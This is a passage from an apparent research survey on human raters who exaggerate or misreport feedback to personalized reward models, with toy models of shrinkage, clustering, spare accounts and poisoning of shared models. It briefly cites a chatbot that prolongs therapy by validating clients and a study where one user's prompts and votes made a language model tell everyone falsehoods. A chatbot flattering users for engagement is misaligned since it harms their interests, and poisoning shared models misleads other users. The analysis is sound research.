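*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes a harder case, in which the algorithm is designed to keep people engaged. The user's deliberate side decides whether to engage with an item, and her impulsive side decides for how long. Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot that prolongs conversations by validating a client's feelings, even if this delays progress.

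Suppose a critical reply is worth 1 to the writer and a flattering one is worth 0.8, but she spends twice as long on flattery once she starts. Most other users want flattery, so the algorithm offers it by default. She can show that she is different by refusing to engage. This costs her 0.8 once and gains her 0.2 in every later exchange, so it takes four later exchanges to break even. In general, she should refuse only if her planning horizon, adjusted for how much she discounts the future, is longer than

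r(critical) / (r(critical) − r(flattering)) = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 exchanges

If she plans less far ahead, she accepts the flattery and the algorithm keeps supplying it. The closer the two replies are in value, the further ahead she needs to plan. If flattery were worth 0.95, she would need to plan 20 exchanges ahead.

A signal that carries a small penalty can help. Suppose that clicking a button to express disinterest lowers her payoff by 0.1. If she clicks it, she can accept just under half of the flattering replies and the algorithm will still learn what she wants. She loses about 0.5 in the first exchange instead of 0.8, and the required horizon falls from 5 exchanges to 3.5. These results assume that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves and that users know what each reply is worth to them. A new user of a real chatbot doesn't know that, so she may need to experiment before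 she can steer it.

### Whether this counts as misreporting

The Blink-182 fan gave a false rating, but whether the writer did depends on which of her preferences count as true. If U, the measure of how much she values a policy, reflects her considered aims, then choosing criticism is honest and choosing flattery is a mistake. If U reflects how much she enjoys each reply, then choosing criticism to improve future replies is a misreport. A developer can't tell which is true from her choices, because they are the same in both cases, but it could make the question clearer by asking which answer she wants her assistant to give instead of which one she likes.

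Ana's case is less obvious, because each extra time she chooses the formal answer, she is choosing the one she prefers. But together those choices overstate how strongly she prefers it, so she is misreporting under Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition. If the developer had asked only which answer she usually prefers, she could have said "formal" without exaggerating.

Misreporting to a private model can be harmless. In a simple example from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a user likes items from two categories but clicks only on items from one, because she knows the platform will then recommend more from that category. She and the platform both do better than if she had clicked on everything she liked. The harm may come later, if the developer changes the system. Cen and colleagues point out that people adapt to a particular algorithm, so data collected under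 one algorithm can mislead a company about another. If a developer replaces the single length setting in Ana's model with a separate setting for each subject, her old choices will wrongly indicate that she wants short answers about history.

### Assistants with memory

Many chatbots now remember facts and preferences from earlier conversations, so each user has a private system they can influence. Unlike a reward model, memory usually adds notes to the chatbot's context instead of training it on comparisons. Still, how people use memory shows whether they manage what an assistant learns about them.

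Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 chatbot users in China for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025). Some withheld or disguised personal details, mainly to protect their privacy. Some also started new chats to escape an instruction that had misdirected the chatbot. But many misunderstood how memory works. Some thought it lasted only for one conversation, so they had no reason to shape what the assistant would remember next week. Others thought their chats became part of the model's general training data, so they may have believed they were influencing everybody's model.

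Users often have little direct say in what a chatbot remembers. ChatGPT created 96 percent of the memories analyzed in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) without a user's request. Of the 20 people studied in *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 15 knew that ChatGPT could share information across conversations, but only 12 were familiar with features such as memory and temporary chats. One participant said that, having learned about memory, they would turn it off or use temporary chats for some tasks. Six participants in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) wanted to delete negative chatbot conversations so that these would not come up again. Deleting a conversation or keeping it out of memory withholds information but doesn't falsify it, so neither is a misreport.

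Users of Character.AI, a service for role-playing with chatbots, go further. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) classifies 1,441 online posts, about 6 percent of those it examined, as describing how users train a chatbot to play a character. These users write sample dialogue, edit the chatbot's replies and adjust their own style. One user warned that people who write only single-sentence messages should expect single-sentence replies. A user who follows this advice may write more than she otherwise would, to teach the chatbot to write more too. This resembles Ana's exaggeration, but the user is setting an example, not giving a false rating.

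## How shared parameters reward exaggeration

Training a model on only one rater's comparisons takes more comparisons than most people will ever give. Developers therefore let raters share part of the model, so each rater's assistant also depends on what other people report. Sharing makes most models more accurate, but it can pull an unusual rater's model toward everyone else's, so a rater who knows her tastes are unusual can gain by overstating them.

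### Why developers pool feedback

A simple reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, called features, and gives each feature a weight. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the language model LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. In *LoRe*'s experiments on PRISM, the average user supplied fewer than four comparisons for training, which is too few to estimate 4,096 separate weights.

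Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, compared their pooled system, PReF, with a separate reward model for each user. The separate models needed about 25 times as much data to perform equally well. Much of the data came from language models simulating users, because few datasets contain several people's opinions of the same pair of answers.

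Adding raters can help more than collecting more comparisons from the same raters. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, a Google DeepMind paper, bounds the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound levels off above zero no matter how many comparisons each rater makes. With a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comparison comes from a newly sampled rater.

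### Park and colleagues' algorithm

Park and colleagues give the most detailed theory of this kind of pooling. Their personalization algorithm builds each rater's reward in three steps:

1. A pretrained language model turns each answer into d features.
2. A shared function ψ, the representation, condenses these into k numbers, where k is much smaller than d.
3. Each rater i has a private vector θᵢ of k weights. Her reward for an answer is the weighted sum ψ(answer) · θᵢ.

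The algorithm fits all the parameters together by maximum likelihood:

maximize Σᵢ Σⱼ ln P(rater i's choice j | ψ, θᵢ), with the length of each θᵢ at most B

Ana's private vector appears only in the terms for her own choices, but ψ appears in every term. Her choices, like every other rater's, therefore help determine the representation that everyone uses.

The fitted rewards may be wrong, so the algorithm also considers other reward functions that give similar results on the recorded comparisons. It picks the policy for each rater that does best in the worst of these cases, relative to a reference policy. Leaving out constants and a small regularization term, Park and colleagues prove that

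shortfall ≤ C · √( k·L/(N·n) + (k + ln(N/δ))/n )

The shortfall is how much less reward a rater gets from her policy than from the best one for her. Each of the N raters provides n comparisons, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C is larger when the comparisons provide less information about the answers the best policy would give. L measures the complexity of the reward model and grows with the number of parameters.

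In the linear version, L is roughly dk + Nk with a shared representation and Nd with separate models. In the earlier example of 1,000 raters, 4,096 features and eight shared dimensions, sharing cuts the parameters per rater from 4,096 to about 41. With ten raters, it cuts them only to 3,285, because most of the reduction comes from dividing the representation's parameters among more people. But only a rater's own comparisons reduce the second term in the bound. The researchers also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a constant times √(k/n), so other people's data can never fully replace a rater's own.

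All these personalization guarantees assume that raters are truthful. The theorem treats each recorded choice as a random draw from the probabilities implied by the rater's true reward function. If Ana's choices follow some other function, the algorithm learns that function instead. Park and colleagues consider strategic raters only in a separate part of the paper, where everyone shares one model. There, they use payments to make honest reporting each rater's best strategy.

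The theorem nevertheless limits what Ana could gain by misreporting. If honest reports already get her within ε of her best possible policy, no misreport can improve her result by more than ε. This argument requires the other raters' reports, honest or not, to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The limit is weak when data are scarce, because some of the theorem's constants grow exponentially with the largest possible reward.

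The experiments did not test that case either. Park and colleagues trained personalized models for five prolific annotators of text summaries, using 5,373 comparisons from each. With the language model LLaMA 3 8B, the personalized models beat a single pooled model, and the difference was statistically significant. A typical chatbot user provides far less data, so her model depends more on other people's data.

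### Other models with the same structure

Several other systems combine shared functions with private weights. The DeepMind researchers say *LoRe* and PReF have the same architecture as their own model. In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) assume that each person has an ideal point and prefers answers closer to it. They build each ideal point as a mixture of a few prototypes learned from everyone's data.

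| Work | Shared component | Private parameters | Limit on private parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Representation of answers | One vector per rater | Maximum length B |
| *LoRe* | Basic reward functions | Weights on the functions | No negative weights; sum of 1 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Basic reward functions | Weights on the functions | Penalty on large weights |
| Chen and colleagues | Prototypes and a map of answers | Weights on the prototypes | No negative weights; sum of 1 |

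Each of these models treats a rater's choices as evidence of her real preferences. None of the experiments described here included raters who tried to manipulate the shared component.

Sharing parameters doesn't by itself give raters a reason to exaggerate. If the shared functions can represent every rater's reported preferences, there are plenty of comparisons, and the private weights are unrestricted, the fit can reproduce each person's report exactly. If Ana doubles the strength of every preference she reports, the algorithm can double her private weights and leave the shared functions alone. In effect she has a separate model, and only the motives to misreport that she would have with one. The DeepMind researchers warn against giving a model so much capacity that it splits into independent ones, because it then loses the benefit of pooling. To keep that benefit, developers limit how closely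 each rater's model can follow her own reports, and those limits can give her a reason to exaggerate.

### A pull toward the average

The simplest example is a model with shrinkage. Suppose each rater wants a particular level of formality, and her n comparisons yield an estimate rᵢ, which we can treat as her report. The developer chooses a level θᵢ for each rater and a common center m to minimize

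Σᵢ [ n(θᵢ − rᵢ)² + λ(θᵢ − m)² ]

The first term penalizes departures from a rater's own report, and the second penalizes departures from the center. Setting the derivatives to zero makes m the average report and gives

θᵢ = a · (own report) + (1 − a) · (average report), where a = n/(n + λ)

With λ = 10, a is 0.5 when each rater makes 10 comparisons and 0.9 when each makes 90. This is a simplified model, not a result from the papers above, but some personalized reward models also penalize each user's deviation from a population average.

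Suppose nine of ten raters want a formality level of 0 and the tenth, Ana, wants 1. Each cares only about how close her own model comes to what she wants. If everyone is honest, the average report is 0.1. With a = 0.5, Ana's model ends up at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Her report affects her model both directly and through the average, so each extra point she reports raises her model's level by 0.55. To get 1, she has to report 1/0.55, or about 1.82.

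| | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's model if she is honest | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Report that gets her exactly 1 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| Each other rater's model if Ana is honest | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Each other rater's model if she exaggerates | 0.09 | 0.011 |

More data per rater weakens the motive to exaggerate, because the developer relies less on the average. At a = 0.9, Ana has little to gain and needs to exaggerate by only 10 percent to get the model she wants. At a = 0.5, exaggeration still gets her exactly that model, but it makes everyone else's slightly too formal. Her squared distance from her ideal falls by 0.20, while the total for the other nine raters rises by 0.05.

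Ana exaggerates mainly to offset the average's pull on her own model. If the developer had fixed the average at 0.1 before she reported, she would need to report 1.9, slightly more than before, because she could no longer move the average in her favor. Adding raters doesn't weaken her incentive to exaggerate. With 999 others at 0 and a = 0.5, an honest report gets her about 0.50, and she has to report almost 2 to get 1, even though her exaggeration now moves each of the other models by only 0.0005. With a single shared average, by contrast, one rater among 1,000 can barely affect what she gets.

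The advice to collect one comparison from each of many raters therefore has a drawback if the developer also uses shrinkage. With λ = 10, one comparison per rater gives a = 1/11. In a large group, an unusual rater would have to exaggerate her distance from the average about elevenfold to offset the pull toward it, though she can hardly do that with a single click.

Ana also needs to know how strong the pull is. If she believes a is 0.5 when it is 0.9, she reports 1.82 and gets 1.66, which misses her ideal by 0.66. An honest report would have missed it by only 0.09.

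### When everyone exaggerates

The other nine raters have a reason to exaggerate too, since Ana pulls their models above 0. Suppose a = 0.5, and everyone knows this and can report any number. The only equilibrium is for Ana to report 1.9 and each of the others to report −0.1. The average is still 0.1, but the models now come out right:

Ana: 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1

Each other rater: 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0

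In general, if tᵢ is what rater i truly wants and t̄ is the average of these ideals, her equilibrium report is

rᵢ = t̄ + (tᵢ − t̄)/a

Each rater multiplies her distance from the average by 1/a, and the developer's formula then multiplies it by a. The exaggerations cancel out in the average. When Ana and Ben shared one assistant, they escalated to the ends of the scale because a single formality level could not satisfy both. Here every rater has her own model, so the escalation can stop once everyone has what she wants.

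We have assumed that raters know exactly what they want, and this outcome looks ideal only under that assumption. Developers use shrinkage because reports contain errors. Suppose Ana has tried only a few formal answers and overestimates her taste for them by 0.4. If she reports honestly, the error shifts her model by only 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22. If she exaggerates enough to offset the shrinkage, the error shifts it by the full 0.4. When everyone does this, each rater gets the model she would have had if the developer had applied no shrinkage to her honest report, so pooling no longer protects her from her own mistakes.

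Offsetting the pull gives up that protection, which can double a rater's expected squared error. This happens if the developer chooses a to minimize that error in a large group and gets a = 0.5, which means that raters' errors vary as much as their true tastes do. A rater who knows nothing about her tastes beyond the evidence in her comparisons therefore does best to report honestly if the others do. Exaggeration helps a rater with better evidence, such as a lawyer who already knows that she needs formal answers every day.

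Accidental clicks are different because Ana's exaggeration doesn't scale them up. If a slip adds 0.4 to her recorded report, it adds 0.22 to her model whether or not she exaggerates. So if she knows her own taste and slips are the only errors, she can exaggerate to remove the pull toward the average and still benefit from the noise reduction.

### When reports have limits

Real systems limit the numbers raters can report. Suppose reports must lie between 0 and 1. In the example above, Ana's honest report is already 1 and the others' are already 0, so nobody can exaggerate and everyone reports honestly. Ana gets 0.55 and the others get 0.05, so nobody gets what she wants.

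Limits can also make exaggeration more harmful to a minority. Suppose the nine others want 0.2 instead of 0, while Ana still wants 1.

| | Ana reports | Each other rater reports | Ana gets | Each other rater gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 1 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Everyone does the best she can | 1 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.20 |

The other nine have room to understate their preference for formality, so they get exactly what they want. Ana is already at the limit and cannot respond, so she ends up worse off than if everyone had been honest. The pull toward the average hurts raters with extreme tastes the most, and they have the least room to offset it.

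Comparisons impose a similar limit, because a rater can't pick the formal answer more than every time. Shenfeld and colleagues penalize large private weights, which pulls each weight toward zero instead of the population average. Suppose a single weight determines Ana's preference between a formal and a casual answer, and she compares such pairs ten times. With a penalty of half the squared weight, the fitted model works out as follows:

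| Formal answers picked | Predicted chance that she prefers the formal answer |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 64% |
| 8 of 10 | 71% |
| 10 of 10 | 84% |

If a rater prefers the formal answer 70 percent of the time, picking it once more in ten comparisons than she honestly would makes the model's prediction almost exactly right. If she prefers it 95 percent of the time, the prediction is too low even when she picks it all ten times.

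A limit on private weights doesn't necessarily limit a rater's influence on the shared functions. In *LoRe*, a user's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so no function can get a weight above 1. If Ana's weight on a brevity function is already 1 and she always picks the shorter answer, the algorithm can fit her choices better by strengthening the function itself. Other users who give that function some weight may then get shorter answers too. Their own choices counteract this by changing their weights, but only weakly if each has supplied fewer than four comparisons. Submitting more comparisons doesn't make Ana count for more in the fit, because the algorithm averages each user's errors before adding up the averages.

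### Preferences that few people share

The number of shared functions gives raters a different motive to exaggerate. Shenfeld and colleagues found that using more than six functions brought little improvement on PRISM. A developer might reasonably stop at six, but a model that predicts most people's choices well can still miss a preference that only a few people hold.

Suppose ten raters judge answers by length, formality and citations, but the model has room for only two shared dimensions. Seven raters care only about length, two only about formality, and Ana only about citations. Each gives her one concern a weight of 1. The best two-dimensional approximation to these preferences keeps the attributes with the largest sums of squared weights:

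| | Length | Formality | Citations | Attributes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 7 | 2 | 1 | Length and formality |
| Ana reports a weight of 1.5 | 7 | 2 | 2.25 | Length and citations |

If Ana is honest, her model ignores citations. If she reports 1.5, her model gives them a weight of 1.5, which is closer to her true weight of 1 than 0 is. The two raters who care about formality then lose the only thing they wanted, and they could exaggerate in turn to get it back. Real training is less clear-cut because the developer sees only scattered comparisons, but Shenfeld and colleagues do first find an approximation of this kind to the table of recorded choices, and then refine it by maximum likelihood.

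Park and colleagues rule out such lopsided cases with a diversity assumption, which requires raters' private vectors to cover every direction of the representation. The squared weights on even the least-used direction must add up to at least a constant times N/k. With 1,000 raters and eight dimensions, N/k is 125. If only Ana cares about citations, with a weight of 1, the total for that direction stays at 1 however many people join. Without the assumption, they can still show that extra raters reduce the average shortfall, but their bound for any particular rater no longer improves as others join.

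If the model does include a direction for citations, Ana's clicks almost entirely determine whether it rewards more links, better sources or longer footnotes, because other people's choices don't depend on citations. But this influence doesn't give her a reason to misreport if she cares only about her own assistant. Nobody else's preferences compete with hers in that direction, so the model can learn what she wants from honest choices, much as a separate model would. She gains by exaggerating only if she needs to get citations included or to offset a penalty on her weights.

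People who join later may inherit her idea of a good citation. Park and colleagues handle a new user by keeping the representation fixed and fitting only that user's private vector. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise learned PReF's shared functions from simulated users before 28 volunteers tried it. After 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred the personalized answers to GPT-4o's standard ones 67 percent of the time. A newcomer to such a system can't add a missing direction by exaggerating, but she may still gain by overstating tastes that the shared functions cover, because PReF also penalizes large weights when it fits a newcomer's preferences.

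## Raters who want to change other people's models

When a newcomer's assistant inherits Ana's idea of a good citation, Ana has influenced it without meaning to. Other raters, such as activists and sellers, want to influence other people's assistants. A personal model doesn't let them do that, so they still have a reason to misreport if their feedback affects anyone else's model.

### Activists, sellers and paid raters

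Many people already try to influence what others see online. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 American users of social media, streaming and music platforms. Thirty-two had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to affect other people's recommendations. Of the 20 who had engaged for this reason, 16 wanted to promote sources they liked or morally supported. One had liked, shared and saved a stranger's fundraising video so that more people would see it. Of the 20 who had avoided content, eight wanted to stop material they considered harmful from spreading. Not all of this was misreporting, since people who promote a creator often like the creator's work.

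Sellers have a financial motive to change other people's models. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* notes that some users who give inaccurate answers may be trying to help or hurt the providers of the recommended items. For example, a hotel owner could pose as an ordinary traveler and always choose answers that mention his hotel.

A paid rater who never uses the product loses nothing if misreporting makes her own personalized model worse. The developer may still fit private parameters to her choices, because it needs them to learn the shared component, but nobody uses the resulting model. Personalization therefore doesn't reduce her motive to misreport if she wants the assistant to favor her side, though a rater who doesn't care what the assistant says has no such motive with or without personalization.

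Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, has raters in a similar position. Volunteers rate short notes that correct or add context to posts. The algorithm predicts each rating from the rater's general leniency, the note's helpfulness, and how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. It estimates each rater's leniency and viewpoint only to judge the notes more fairly. Everyone sees the same published notes, so a rater who distorts these estimates of herself doesn't get a worse service.

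Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Once about 12 percent of raters consistently marked down notes they considered helpful, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. A filter that removes raters who often disagree with the consensus worked while there were few bad raters, but above 12 percent the bad raters shifted the consensus itself. Even with only honest raters, the algorithm failed to publish more than 40 percent of the helpful notes in simulations of this size.

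### The price of moving the average

An activist who does use her own assistant has something to lose. In the earlier ten-rater example with a = 0.5, Ana wants a formality level of 1, the others want 0, and each rater's model is halfway between her own report and the average. Suppose Ana now also wants the average to be 1. The average affects everyone else's model, and a newcomer who has given no feedback gets a model set exactly to it. Ana chooses her report to minimize

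(her model − 1)² + κ · (average − 1)²

where κ is the weight she gives to the average. If the others report 0, each point she reports raises her own model by 0.55 and the average by 0.1. Her best report is therefore

r = (0.55 + 0.1κ) / (0.3025 + 0.01κ)

| | Ana reports | Ana's model | Average | Each other rater's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| κ = 0 | 1.82 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
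| κ = 1 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| κ = 10 | 3.85 | 2.12 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| She cares only about the average | 10 | 5.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With κ = 10, Ana accepts an assistant more than twice as formal as she wants, and the average still moves less than halfway to her target. Steering the shared part also moves her personal model away from what she wants. If everyone used one model set to the average, she would not face this tradeoff, because a report of 10 would give her and everybody else a formality level of 1. The last row applies to a paid rater with Ana's views, whose report produces a private model at 5.5 that she never has to use.

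The more raters there are, the more Ana must distort her own model to move the average by a given amount. With 999 others at 0, each point she reports still raises her own model by about 0.5 but raises the average by only 0.001, so setting κ to 10 increases her best report only from 2.00 to 2.04. But she may care more about the average when it affects more people. If κ is 1,000, she reports 5.97 and accepts an assistant at about 3, although this moves the average only to 0.006.

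The other raters can protect their own models by adjusting their reports, but newcomers have no such protection. Suppose there are again ten raters, κ is 10, and everyone except Ana cares only about their own model. In equilibrium, Ana reports 4.53 and each of the others reports −0.24, which brings their own models back to 0. A newcomer's assistant starts at the average report, which is 0.24 here and would have been 0.10 if everyone had been honest.

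### Accounts that nobody uses

Ana can avoid the price by opening a second account and never using its assistant. She reports 1 from the account she uses and 10 from the other. The average of the eleven reports is now 1, and so is her own model:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

She gets everything she wants, whatever the value of κ, while the other nine raters' models rise to 0.5. She reports honestly from the account she uses. With one account, she could choose only outcomes in which her own model was 5.5 times as far from 0 as the average. With two accounts and no limits on reports, she can choose any combination of values for her own model and the average.

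Limits on reports make a single extra account much less useful. If reports must lie between 0 and 1, two accounts that both report 1 raise the average only to 2/11, or 0.18. Ana would need nine accounts to raise it to 0.5, so a determined activist or seller has a reason to control many accounts. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) studies this kind of coordination in Community Notes, where one party can make the accounts it controls look like raters with diverse views.

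Companies that train a model together may not even need a second account. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, study federated learning, in which participants improve a shared model without handing over their raw data. In their simplest case, several firms estimate the same quantity, such as average demand, and a server averages the estimates they send. Each firm's payoff is

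(average squared error of the other firms) − λ · (its own squared error)

Here λ measures how much a firm cares about its own accuracy compared with damaging its rivals'. A firm can add noise to the estimate it sends, then subtract that noise from the average it gets back, which its rivals can't do because they don't know what the noise was. Dorner and colleagues show that firms often have an incentive to manipulate so strongly that collaboration becomes useless. An ordinary chatbot user has less scope for this, because she gets a finished assistant and can't easily remove the effect of her own false feedback. Her motive may also differ, since an activist wants other people's models to share her views, while these firms want their rivals' models to be wrong.

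### How far one user can move a shared model

Even if a developer prevents people from opening several accounts, a single user may be able to move the shared model a long way. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove this for a general form of personalized learning. Each user i has a personal model θᵢ, and all users share a model m. Training minimizes

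Σᵢ [ error of θᵢ on user i's data + λ · (distance between θᵢ and m)² ]

The ten-rater example is a version of this with a single number for each model. Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider a penalty on the distance itself instead of its square.

They first prove a guarantee for honest users. Suppose each honest user has a preferred model and supplies data that reflect it, with some random error. If each honest user supplies enough data, all of their personal models will be arbitrarily close to their preferred ones, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, whatever data the other users supply. This is because a personal model's errors on a user's data add up as she provides more, while the penalty for differing from the shared model does not, so her data eventually outweigh the penalty.

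The guarantee covers linear and logistic regression. Logistic regression includes the Bradley–Terry model when each answer's reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, so the guarantee applies to personalized reward models of this kind. It does not generally cover neural networks in which every layer is trainable. The amount of data an honest user needs depends on what other users submit, so a developer can't promise in advance that, say, 500 comparisons will be enough.

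The guarantee for personal models doesn't protect the shared one. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, under the squared penalty, one strategic user can bring the shared model as close as she likes to any target, whatever data the others supply. The proof assumes that the error function is convex, which rules out local minima that aren't global, and that training satisfies some technical conditions. In linear regression, she needs only one false data point, but with many users that point would have to be so extreme that a basic check for outliers could flag it.

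The guarantee for honest users also helps the strategic user, because the algorithm can't tell whether her data reflect her real preferences. With enough false data, she can give her personal model almost any setting she likes. The squared penalty then pulls the shared model toward her personal model, and the pull grows with the distance between them. This is why Ana could bring the average to 1 by reporting 10. With the unsquared penalty, each user's pull has a fixed maximum, however extreme her personal model is.

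Farhadkhani and colleagues tested both penalties on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each. An eleventh user wanted the shared model to label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, with every 9 labeled as a 0. She succeeded under the squared penalty but failed under the unsquared one. In a further test with the squared penalty, she could influence training only through her data, and her 2,000 false data points outweighed the honest users' 60,000. Some of those points were not valid images, and an equally effective attack using only valid images needed far more data. A variant aimed at the average of the other users' personal models also worked, so an attack can harm existing users as well as newcomers.

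No algorithm can rule out this kind of influence. If one user in eleven is strategic, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model's distance from the honest users' average will be less than a tenth of the largest disagreement among those honest users. If at least half the users are strategic, no algorithm can guarantee any such limit. Discarding outliers is a risky defense because it may silence minorities, as Farhadkhani and colleagues point out.

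The theorems apply only partly to the feedback used to train chatbots. The strategic user in the digit experiment made up her own data, while a paid rater usually compares answers that the developer has chosen. The rater can pick the formal answer every time, but she can't submit a comparison she wasn't shown. People who use a chatbot have more freedom because they write the prompts. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user's prompts and votes could make a language model give false information to everyone. That experiment used a single model for all users, so it doesn't show how much a personal model would have protected them.

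### Misreports that help other people

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the effect of a self-serving misreport on other people's welfare as an externality, a side effect that the person responsible has no selfish reason to consider. But this effect can also be good. Fedorova and colleagues analyze campaigns in which users of a recommender system deliberately engage with content they believe the algorithm suppresses. For instance, TikTok users have organized to promote books by marginalized authors.

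In their model, a majority and a minority like completely different items. The platform can't learn everyone's tastes in full, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the ratings. If everyone rates honestly and the minority's patterns are too weak to keep, every majority user gets her favorite item, while minority users get popular items that are worth nothing to them.

Suppose nine readers rate a thriller 1 and a poetry collection 0, while a tenth, Dan, does the opposite. The platform drops any pattern whose strength, the sum of squared ratings it accounts for, is below 1.5. Some of the thriller readers then rate the poetry 0.9 to help Dan.

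| Thriller readers who rate the poetry 0.9 | Strongest pattern | Second pattern | Dan's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | Thriller |
| Four | 10.9 | 2.3 | Poetry |
| All nine | 16.8 | 0.5 | Thriller |

If four of the nine other users each give a false rating, Dan gets the book he wants. All nine still get the thriller, because even the four who helped him rated it higher than Dan's book. If all nine give false ratings, the plan fails, because nearly everyone then rates the two books similarly. One pattern then accounts for most of the data, and the platform drops the pattern that distinguishes Dan.

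Fedorova and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that the campaign promotes a single item, that the minority users who like this item don't like any others, and that everyone in the campaign gives it the same false rating. The rating has to be high enough for the platform to keep the pattern, but lower than the rating each majority user gives her own favorite. Under these and some technical conditions, everyone who likes the promoted item gets it and nobody gets a worse recommendation. The platform also benefits, whether it values accurate recommendations or total engagement. They prove similar results for some cases where the groups' tastes overlap.

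Such a campaign could do harm in a reward model with a fixed number of shared dimensions. In the earlier example with only two dimensions, raters who exaggerated an interest in citations to help Ana could have pushed out formality, which two other people wanted. The platform in Fedorova and colleagues' model has no fixed limit and keeps every pattern that is strong enough, so it can add Dan's without dropping anyone else's.

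Fedorova and colleagues also tested a campaign on data from Goodreads, a site where readers list and review books. They trained a small language model to predict which two of four young-adult books a reader would add to her shelf. They then altered the training data as if fans of popular books had each added one of ten little-known books and shown interest in some of the authors' earlier work. Before the campaign, the model recommended these books to 7 to 58 percent of the test readers who had actually shelved them, depending on the author. Afterward, it recommended them to 90 to 100 percent, and its overall accuracy barely changed. However, the simulated campaign included 80 percent of the readers of popular books, far more than a real campaign would probably recruit, and only 10 to 26 test readers had shelved each author's book.

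## Groups found by clustering the feedback

When a developer trains one reward model for each learned group, misreporting can benefit a rater in two ways. She can pull her group's model toward her own taste or change which groups the algorithm forms.

### Fitting models and groups together

Park and colleagues adapt their clustering algorithm from federated learning. It starts from a shared representation learned beforehand and looks for the K reward models that maximize

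Σᵢ maxₖ Σⱼ ln P(rater i's choice j | reward model k)

For each rater, only the model that makes her choices most likely counts, and she gets that model. The practical version alternates between assigning each rater to a group and refitting each group's model.

As the number of groups increases, the variance term in Park and colleagues' bound on the raters' total shortfall grows and the bias term shrinks. When the variance term dominates, halving the bound takes about 16 times as many comparisons per rater, compared with four times for their fully personalized algorithm. The bound covers only the total, so one unusual rater can do badly even when the total shortfall is small.

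When five prolific annotators were sorted into two groups, the group models based on LLaMA 3 8B predicted choices significantly better than a pooled model.

### Five raters and two models

A smaller example shows what a dishonest rater could do. Suppose each rater reports a formality level. The algorithm splits the raters into two groups and sets each group's model to the group's average report. It chooses the split that minimizes the total squared distance between each report and its group's model. Two raters want 0, two want 1, and Ana wants 0.4.

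If everyone is honest, the clustering puts Ana with the raters at 0, because that split has a smaller total squared distance (0.11) than putting her with the raters at 1 (0.24). Her model is then the average of 0, 0 and 0.4, which is 0.13.

The rater can raise her group's model by exaggerating, but if she reports more than 0.5, the algorithm moves her to the other group, whose model is then at least 0.83. The most she can get while staying in her group is just under 0.17, by reporting just under 0.5.

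If Ana instead reports 5, her report is so far from the others that the best split gives her a model of her own and merges everyone else into one group, with a model at 0.5. Any report above about 2.2 has the same effect.

| Ana reports | Models trained | Ana gets, if her data decide | Ana gets, if she can choose | Raters at 0 get | Raters at 1 get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (the truth) | 0.13 and 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1 |
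| Just under 0.5 | 0.17 and 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 and 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The other four raters' total squared distance from what they want is 0.04 if Ana is honest and 0.06 if she reports just under 0.5. If she reports 5, their total is 1.00, and nobody ever uses the model at 5. Reporting 5 reduces Ana's own squared distance from 0.07 to 0.01, provided she can use the model at 0.5.

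### Assignment by data or free choice

If the developer assigns each rater a model based on their data, as Park and colleagues do, Ana gets a far too formal assistant if she reports 5. Her best report under this rule is just under 0.5. If she can instead switch to any model the developer has trained, she does better by reporting 5.

Assigning raters to groups by their data doesn't prevent them from changing the groups when a small exaggeration is enough to do so. *Constant-Approximate and Constant-Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (Fullerton, Hu and Plaxton, 2025) gives an example. In a version with numbers, four raters want 0, 1, 1 and 2.1, and the developer places two models to minimize the total distance from each report to the nearest model. Honest reports put the models at 1 and 2.1, so the rater who wants 0 gets the model at 1. If she reports −0.2 instead, the models go to −0.2 and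 1. Her model is then 0.2 from what she wants, and the rater who wants 2.1 gets a model 1.1 away. Fullerton and colleagues show that such a misreport can shrink a person's distance by any factor.

Ana can also use a spare account to get around assignment by data. If she reports 5 from that account and honestly reports 0.4 from her main one, the algorithm gives the spare account its own model and everyone else a model at 0.48, almost exactly what she wants.

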